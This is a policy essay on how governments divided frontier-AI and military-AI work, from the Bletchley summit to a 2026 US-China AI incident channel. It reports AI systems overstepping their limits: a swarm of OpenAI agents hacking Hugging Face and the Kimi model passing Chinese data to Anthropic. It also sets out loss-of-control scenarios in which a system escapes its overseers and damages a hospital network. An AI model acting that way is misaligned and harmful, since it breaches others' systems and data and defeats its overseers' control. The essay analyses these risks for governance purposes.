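In London on 1 November 2023, US Vice President Harris named the states that had endorsed the arms control bureau's declaration on military AI. The same day, at Bletchley Park, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an institute to test the most capable commercial models. Most governments divided the work in much the same way over the next three years. Arms control officials dealt with how armed forces use AI, while technology and commerce ministries, and later the staffs of presidents and prime ministers, dealt with the companies that build frontier AI.

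### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then nine months old, organised the Bletchley summit. The agenda focused on the danger that people would misuse frontier models, for instance to prepare biological or cyber attacks, and the danger that developers would lose control of them. Arms control officials had worked on biological weapons for half a century, but the government wanted executives from the leading AI companies to attend, and DSIT was the ministry that dealt with those companies. China sent a vice minister of science and technology. China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised these dangers and promised to cooperate on research.

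South Korea divided AI diplomacy among its ministries. Its science ministry and DSIT chaired the ministers' session of the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and its foreign and defence ministries hosted the REAIM summit there four months later. President Macron's office led the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India's electronics and information technology ministry hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi, in February 2026.

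By then frontier AI was only one subject among many. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists translation, lost jobs and the electricity use of data centres among the main topics, and notes that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The United States and China were among the 86 countries that signed, though both had declined to endorse the REAIM text in A Coruña just over two weeks earlier. Legal force cannot explain the difference, since neither text was binding. A government gives up less by praising trustworthy AI in general than by accepting guidance for its own armed forces.

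### The safety institutes and their new names

The most lasting result of the summits was a new kind of office, the AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. A year later, offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its mission statement. They compare ways of testing models and do not negotiate limits on them. Neither China nor Russia was a founding member.

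Almost every body involved has since changed its name or its place in government.

| Original body | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| DSIT, Britain's technology ministry | Abolished in July 2026 |
| UK AI Safety Institute, in DSIT | AI Security Institute, under the Cabinet Office |
| US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still in Commerce |
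| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name it has since changed. According to ExecutiveGov, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But the centre stayed in the same standards agency and kept similar duties. CAISI later announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

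The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has since met in Seoul and published a document on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This work is useful, but governments can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability without agreeing on what to do when a model has it.

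### From ministries to heads of government

Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in his first week in office. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce would work alongside the prime minister's own staff. Other parts of AI policy went to the business and culture departments. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found it unclear how much of this the minister nominally in charge of AI would oversee day to day.

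On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

In Washington, the Commerce Department began with the largest share of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calculates that nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan involve the department. Its testing centre is small and unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 a new director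 lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)), and the head of the parent agency has been acting director since July. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

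The White House has meanwhile taken on more of the work itself. A June order gave tasks on AI and cyber defence to the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", using his administration's term for AI, to coordinate federal AI work. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and the other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names Clayton and the trade commission's chairman as joint heads. Neither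 account mentions anyone from the State Department. By November the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office as well, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News.

As frontier AI became more urgent, both governments moved responsibility for it up to the head of government's staff rather than to the officials who negotiate on weapons.

### The clauses that leave out military AI

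Lawmakers and diplomats wrote the same division into the main civilian texts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, exempted only military systems, and member governments added defence and national security during the negotiations.

The word "exclusively" matters for frontier AI. If a company sells one model to both banks and an army, the Act still covers the model because of its civilian customers, but it does not govern the army's use of it. EU lawmakers reasoned in the preamble that public international law was a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But the CCW parties have so far failed to agree on binding international rules specific to autonomous weapons.

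The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Article 3 states: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The negotiators had little choice about this exclusion, which they took almost word for word from the organisation's founding statute of 1949. They also decided, this time by choice, that parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

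The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and confined both to the "non-military domain". The panel can assess whether a commercial model is dangerous, but military use of the same model is a matter for the First Committee and the "structured dialogue" that begins in Geneva in 2027.

### Risks that fall between the two sides

These clauses work well enough for a targeting program or a tool for sorting job applications, but much less well when someone uses a civilian model for a hostile purpose or when a model causes harm that nobody intended.

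Cyberattacks are the most immediate example. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One recent attack hit the ministry that pays pensions and benefits, and its speed suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was continuing. A criminal who uses a commercial model to break into a benefits system is not fighting a war, and the model is not a weapon under any CCW protocol. The First Committee discusses security in cyberspace, but mainly how states should behave. The institutes are therefore responsible for testing models for hacking skills, and cyber agencies are responsible for defending the networks.

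AI help with designing weapons is a harder case because a treaty already covers part of it. The Biological Weapons Convention requires states to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons, but it has no rules for testing chatbots. Testers also need to know which answers would really help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and weapons specialists have much of that knowledge. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute formed a task force to test models for such risks. Its initial members included the Pentagon, the Energy Department and its laboratories, which have weapons expertise, but not the State Department, whose diplomats work on the treaties.

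Loss of control fits arms control least well. Humanitarian law assumes a conflict in which somebody decided to attack. If a company's own system escapes its overseers and damages a hospital network, there may be no attacker and no conflict. In a letter of 29 November, quoted by Burnham in Byrne's transcript, the AI Security Institute warned that AI might outpace people's efforts to supervise it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. Britain has started to deal with loss of control through domestic law. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposes to consider it under a bill on cyber security, to look at how operators might report near misses, and to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could develop faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

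All of these risks have received attention, but each involves several offices that mostly answer to their own governments. The United States, China and Russia have no international body in which they discuss all of these risks together.

### Why governments divided the work

The most obvious explanation is that private companies own the technology. An arms control bureau is used to dealing with other governments, but a government that wants to examine a frontier model has to ask the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. It made sense to give that relationship to a ministry that companies already knew.

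Private ownership has not kept arms control out of other industries, though. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies must declare certain products, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. In the United States, the Commerce Department collects the declarations from industry while the State Department handles the diplomacy. Governments could have divided responsibility for frontier AI in a similar way. Private ownership explains why commerce and technology ministries became involved, but not why arms control diplomats had so small a part in the international side.

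A shortage of technical staff only partly explains why arms control bureaus did not take on this work. They had few machine learning specialists in 2023, but so did DSIT until it recruited them. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the AI Security Institute had over a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute attracted them despite paying less than the private sector. A foreign ministry with the same money and political backing might have hired many of the same people. The American case also suggests that staffing was not decisive, since CAISSI has kept its role without a permanent director or much money. The bureaus' lack of expertise is now a good reason not to move the work to them, but it results largely from the decision to put the work elsewhere.

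Mandates explain more, because both the CCW and US arms control law are limited to weapons and armed forces. A CCW chair who proposed rules for training a chatbot would lose on procedural grounds before anyone discussed the substance. But legislators and ministers can change a national office's remit, and the General Assembly can create new forums by majority vote. Mandates therefore explain why existing arms control bodies did not extend their work to frontier AI, but not why so few governments tried to change those mandates.

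The best explanation for this is that states wanted to keep civilian rules from applying to their armed forces. EU governments themselves widened the AI Act's military exclusion. In 2024 an American official said openly that the drafters of the General Assembly's first AI resolution had left out military uses to get consensus. The contrast between New Delhi and A Coruña also fits this explanation. Once governments had excluded military uses from the civilian texts, they had less reason to send diplomats who specialise in those uses, and sending them might have alarmed other governments.

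That motive mostly explains the international texts, while the need to work with companies mattered more inside governments. Together these two reasons account for most of the split, and the mandates helped maintain it.

### China's arms control department

China's foreign ministry divided the subject less clearly. Its Department of Arms Control first treated AI as a matter of strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which nuclear powers have no incentive to attack first. The Japan Times (2022) reported that in January 2022 the department's head, Fu Cong, suggested the five recognised nuclear powers discuss AI along with missile defence and outer space. By the end of that year, the department's interest in AI extended well beyond strategic stability.

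*Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the department's list of position papers at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has seven entries from November 2022 to September 2025. Only one, a submission to the United Nations in April 2025, is specifically about military AI. The others include a paper on ethics, President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a plan to help developing countries build their abilities, and an "AI+" initiative on international cooperation. In Britain or the United States, papers like these would have come from a technology ministry or the head of government's office.

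A department may post papers that other people wrote, so the list alone does not prove that arms control officials made the policy. Their activities are better evidence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs identifies Sun Xiaobo as the department's director general and, in the title of his August 2026 speech, also as the ministry's "Coordinator for AI Affairs". On 9 October, Sun led the Chinese delegation in the First Committee's general debate. He therefore spoke for the ministry on both general AI governance and disarmament within seven weeks.

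Sun's August speech at a UN dialogue in Xi'an, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), covered open-source models, economic growth, the restoration of the Terracotta Warriors, and the danger that a few countries and companies would monopolise AI. He supported the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue and mentioned the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded. He also said that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. He said little about weapons and did not discuss how armed forces use AI.

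The department has also kept responsibility for military AI. Its deputy head led China's delegation to the REAIM summit in Seoul, according to Global Times. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at the UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026 and called the military use of AI an irreversible trend (Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026)). The arms control white paper from China's State Council Information Office (2025) has a chapter on security governance in "emerging fields". The department's recent notices in *Activities*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, include a spokesperson's remarks on American use of AI in cyberattacks, one of the risks that other governments have trouble categorizing.

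The department's work on general AI governance went well beyond a few position papers and was continuing in the second half of 2026, but it had clear limits. The official description of the department's functions still lists arms control, nonproliferation, export control and security, but not AI. The title of coordinator suggests that other parts of the ministry share the work. Sun referred to China's rules for generative AI, but domestic regulators had issued them. The ministry's papers do not show arms control officials testing models or supervising companies.

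China's example shows that an arms control office can represent its country on civilian AI if the ministry wants it to. It is weaker evidence that handling civilian AI and arms control together leads to combined rules, because China also presents the two in separate papers and forums. Sun has no single American counterpart, since the White House and the Treasury now handle US talks with China on AI.

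### Should disarmament bodies take on frontier AI?

The best argument for involving arms control officials is verification. Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. In October his government promised support for "AI verification", which means checking developers' claims about how they built, tested and assessed a system. Arms control officials know a lot about designing checks that a suspicious party will accept. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a plant can cover sensitive equipment during an inspection as long as it shows its compliance another way. AI companies also worry about trade secrets. At the hearing on 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

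Membership is another argument for involving disarmament bodies. China and Russia both belong to the CCW and vote in the First Committee, but the institutes' network began without them. An agreement on keeping humans in control would be much less useful if it left out a country with some of the leading developers. Disarmament diplomats are also used to working with governments that distrust each other, and some of their offices have run the communications links that states use in a crisis. If a company's AI system spread into another country's networks, that country might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could help prevent retaliation.

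The case against mainly concerns the forums. Under the CCW's consensus rule, Russia could hold up a text on model testing as easily as one on autonomous weapons. Companies would have no formal vote, although they would have to carry out most of the text's requirements. Many developing countries want better access to AI, as Sun's speech and the New Delhi declaration reflect, and could suspect that talks in a disarmament body were a step towards restricting it. Military powers might also become more secretive if they thought a civilian safety test could reveal something about their forces. The United States voted against even three days of informal exchanges on military AI.

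Disarmament talks also move very slowly compared with the technology. METR (2026), which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it was about an hour on METR's largely software-based tasks. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. In the same twenty months, the CCW parties finished one text and postponed the decision on its legal form.

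If that rate continued, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The CCW group first meets under its new mandate in March 2027, about one doubling time after the parties agreed to the mandate. By the time the group reports in 2028, models might complete tasks that take a person more than a year of work. The trend may not last that long, and a time horizon measures how much a model can do rather than how dangerous it is. But a limit based on today's models would probably be outdated before anyone adopted it.

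Civilian diplomacy has not kept up either. Governments held four summits in 27 months, and the last summit's declaration contained no concrete commitments. The institutes move faster because they can test a new model without waiting for other countries to agree. Some rules would also take longer to become outdated than others. A duty to report serious incidents, or to let outside experts check a developer's claims, would make as much sense for the models of 2028 as for those of 2026.

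On balance, it would be a mistake to hand frontier AI to the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament, where a single objection can block a decision. It would be much better to borrow their diplomats. UNIDIR, with its new centre on AI, could train them or bring them together with developers. Britain has yet to give details of its support for AI verification, and a few officials who have negotiated inspections could help design it without a mandate from either body.

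## 2024 to November 2026: US talks with China on AI pass to the White House and the Treasury

China and the United States both belong to the CCW and vote in the First Committee, but officials from outside arms control have led their direct talks on AI. The White House and the State Department's technology envoy ran the talks under President Biden, and the Treasury took charge under President Trump. By the end of November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they had published only a few sentences about either.

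### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI at their summit in California in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Washington was treating AI as a technology issue. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the US delegation. Beijing was treating AI as part of its relations with the United States, and its foreign ministry chose its department for North America and Oceania over its arms control department, although the arms control department was already publishing papers on AI.

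The two sides also wanted different things. American officials came to discuss the risks of advanced AI and complained that China was misusing the technology. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats usually use "candid" to mean that people disagreed openly.

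The US and China held no second round under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

US and Chinese arms control officials briefly had their own channel. Mallory Stewart, whose bureau wrote the US declaration on military AI, met her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, in Washington in November 2023. China suspended those talks in July 2024 to protest US arms sales to Taiwan. After that, the White House could reach a joint position on AI and nuclear weapons before Biden left office only through the two countries' leaders.

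Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, and each government reported the point in its own account of the meeting.

The agreement took considerable diplomatic effort, even though almost nobody argues for letting a machine start a nuclear war. Chinese officials tend to suspect that American proposals to reduce risk are attempts to hold China back. Russia had resisted similar language in multilateral meetings, so China also had to take a position that its partner had not.

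The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A warning centre could still rely on AI to judge whether a radar track was a missile, and a president could then base the decision on the AI's mistake. The arms control bureau's nuclear clause, which it dropped in 2023, had also covered actions that inform the decision.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later argued that there was no substitute for direct dialogue between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It said the Geneva talks ended mainly because the diplomats and White House officials who led them had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over those models. That probably puts too much blame on the staff, since the next administration largely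 eliminated the special envoy's office and might have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

### How the Treasury got the job

The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said China was interested because the United States was ahead.

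Five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). According to Asia Society, the US government had not issued a matching statement by the summer.

Bessent got the job because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had put him in charge of. He also had a long-standing interest in AI. But the Treasury had not played a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expected his small staff to struggle with the other agencies that wanted to take part.

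It called the State Department's arms control bureau the "natural home" for the arms control part of a dialogue, since the bureau dealt with escalation and strategic stability. But it expressed doubt that an arms control framework would work if the talks were mostly about testing and releasing commercial models, where so much money is at stake.

### From New York to the White House, September 2026

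Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's trade negotiations with the United States, in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to talk. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described economic and trade consultations and added one sentence saying the teams had also discussed AI.

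Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the result over the following day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. Each describes a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" throughout and said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the State Council "in" November.

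The difference in names is mostly cosmetic, but officials drafting a treaty would have settled what to call the subject before announcing an agreement on it.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). For military AI, that work could matter as much as the new AI safety channel, since a commander who sees a drone behaving strangely will want to reach the other side's armed forces.

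A week after the summit, the alert procedure was still only an idea. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported on 3 October that Bessent "plans to propose" the procedure and thought Beijing would agree. Most likely, the leaders had agreed there should be a channel and left officials to work out how to use it.

Bessent told Brown that his talks with He had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent thought the Chinese had not realised the power of their own open models, which anyone can download and adapt. An incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company, had helped change their minds, he said.

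### The November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The dialogue on "superintelligence" was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also have a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also discussed tariff cuts, purchases of American farm goods and a new Board of Investment.

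Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI security risks and always keep AI under human control. His sentence on AI does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's call, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

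The accounts are compatible, since human control of all AI would include its military uses, and Xi may have said more in the meeting than his officials published. But the only evidence for an agreement on military decisions is one American official's statement on television, and neither government appears to have published a text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

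Bessent's wording leaves unclear which military actions would require a person to be involved. If a drone found and attacked a single truck, a person would have to be involved under his first phrase, because the attack is a "military decision", but the drone might be free to act alone under his second, because the attack is hardly a "major" military action. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean approving the target, setting the limits of the attack in advance, or just switching the drone on.

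CCW delegates had argued over these possibilities for years. Their Review Conference was in session in Geneva while Trump and Xi met, and the US delegation there was resisting binding rules. That was consistent with the Shenzhen understanding, which was not binding either. The diplomats in Geneva knew what each word would commit the armed forces to, but they had no visible part in the leaders' agreement.

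If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 Lima commitment, because it covers all armed force, not only nuclear weapons. It is also much less certain than the Lima commitment, which both governments published.

### How the alert channel compares with earlier hotlines

Journalists quickly compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington had to trust a telegraph messenger to carry its messages without stopping to chat.

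The hotline only connected people, but the agreements that followed it set out when a government had to send a message and what it had to do next.

| Arrangement | What prompts a message | Who handles it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | A leader's decision that there is an emergency | Operators in each capital; the Pentagon in Washington | Nothing specified |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war; some missile launches | Mainly the hotline | Immediate notice; the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless |
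| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents between ships or aircraft | Naval attachés | A yearly review by both navies |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Either side's wish to talk | The two defence ministries | Nothing specified |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | "AI incidents", not publicly defined | Not announced | Not announced |

The AI channel is closer to the 1963 hotline than to the 1971 agreement, whose negotiators could name the event that worried them most, an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An "AI incident" could be almost anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give.

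Two real cases show how hard it can be to decide when one government should warn the other. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China was not the target, so it had no obvious claim to a warning. But if the agents had gone on to attack a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know at once that the US government had not sent them. In the other case, the Chinese model Kimi passed Chinese data to an American company. It is hard to say which government should have alerted the other, or how Washington would have known unless Anthropic told it.

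Companies will usually notice such incidents first, so the channel depends on what they report to their own governments and how quickly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could work as a confidence-building measure, but that private companies were missing from it.

### Who would answer, and what they would have to do

Neither government has named the office that will staff the line. A Treasury official could pass a message to the White House during trade talks, but a cyber agency in Beijing might send an alert overnight. Someone on duty would have to understand it and know whom to contact.

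The State Department already had staff who did this at its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the arms control bureau ran. They exchanged treaty notifications with Moscow around the clock. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same links to warn each other about cyber incidents, which is probably the closest precedent for an AI alert. However, the centre was built for treaty partners, and China has never joined the treaties behind most of its exchanges with Moscow.

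China's record with hotlines is poor. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Ruhl writes that China also ignored its crisis lines in 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. But the defence hotline helped in 2020, when the top American general reportedly used it to assure a worried Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. China-US Focus concludes from this mixed record that an AI hotline would be of questionable value.

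A hotline that people sometimes ignore is better than none, but an agreed procedure would give them more reason to answer it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. He thought the two governments could agree on these without first trusting each other.

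In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would define incidents, exchange information regularly, write notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the forum where American and Chinese military officers discuss safety at sea. Technical officials, industry and cyber specialists would have subgroups, while existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI. Ruhl would go further and have each side give notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches.

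The receiving government would find it hard to know what to believe. A government that had deliberately attacked a power grid could call and blame a runaway agent. If an agent really had escaped, its government might not admit it, or might not want to hand over the records that would prove its innocence. The 1971 agreement at least required the weapon's owner to try to make it harmless. An equivalent duty for AI might be to shut down the system and preserve its logs, but neither government has announced one.

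### Authority and speed, or careful drafting

The case for the Treasury's route is that it produced results quickly. In May the leaders agreed to hold a dialogue, and in September they agreed to set up a channel. Those four months are little more than the gap between two CCW sessions. Bessent had Trump's backing and could raise the subject directly with He, who had Xi's backing. No arms control official on either side could have done that in 2026.

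The timing was also good because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out, Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results were similar to his company's. Carnegie wanted the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for such risks, which is close to what Bessent promised in November.

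Some people prefer the agreement to stay vague and see the lack of a text as an advantage. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns against any enforceable limit, arguing that other countries would use such a limit to catch up with the United States. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

That argument is reasonable for limits on training models, but not for an alert channel. A list of incidents and a telephone number would not slow any American company. Without them, officials would have to decide during a crisis whether an event was serious enough to report and who should report it.

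The two governments also lack people suited to writing the technical parts. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who can test models have little power and their more powerful colleagues cannot do the testing. The Commerce Department's testing centre has the most expertise on the American side but no control over model releases. China's nearest equivalent is a network of institutes, not a government agency, and the Chinese foreign ministry cannot give orders to the regulators or the army. Asia Society thinks a leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process" unless offices with both expertise and authority support it.

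Critics can also point out that the person responsible for AI safety talks with China is bargaining over tariffs and commenting on chip exports at the same time. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", but if the trade talks collapse, the same two delegations would have to maintain the alert channel.

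Moving AI talks to arms control officials would not remove that danger. China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in 2024 over Taiwan, an issue even less related to those talks than tariffs are to AI. A channel is more likely to survive a dispute if officials on both sides test the line every week and meet once a year regardless of political tensions, as the American and Soviet navies did for much of the Cold War.

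The Treasury is probably the right office to get an agreement from Xi's government for now, but it is not well suited to writing or running one. Bessent could keep the lead but have the arms control bureau draft the notification rules and have the testing centre define the incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are also due to decide on the tariff cuts and the trade truce.
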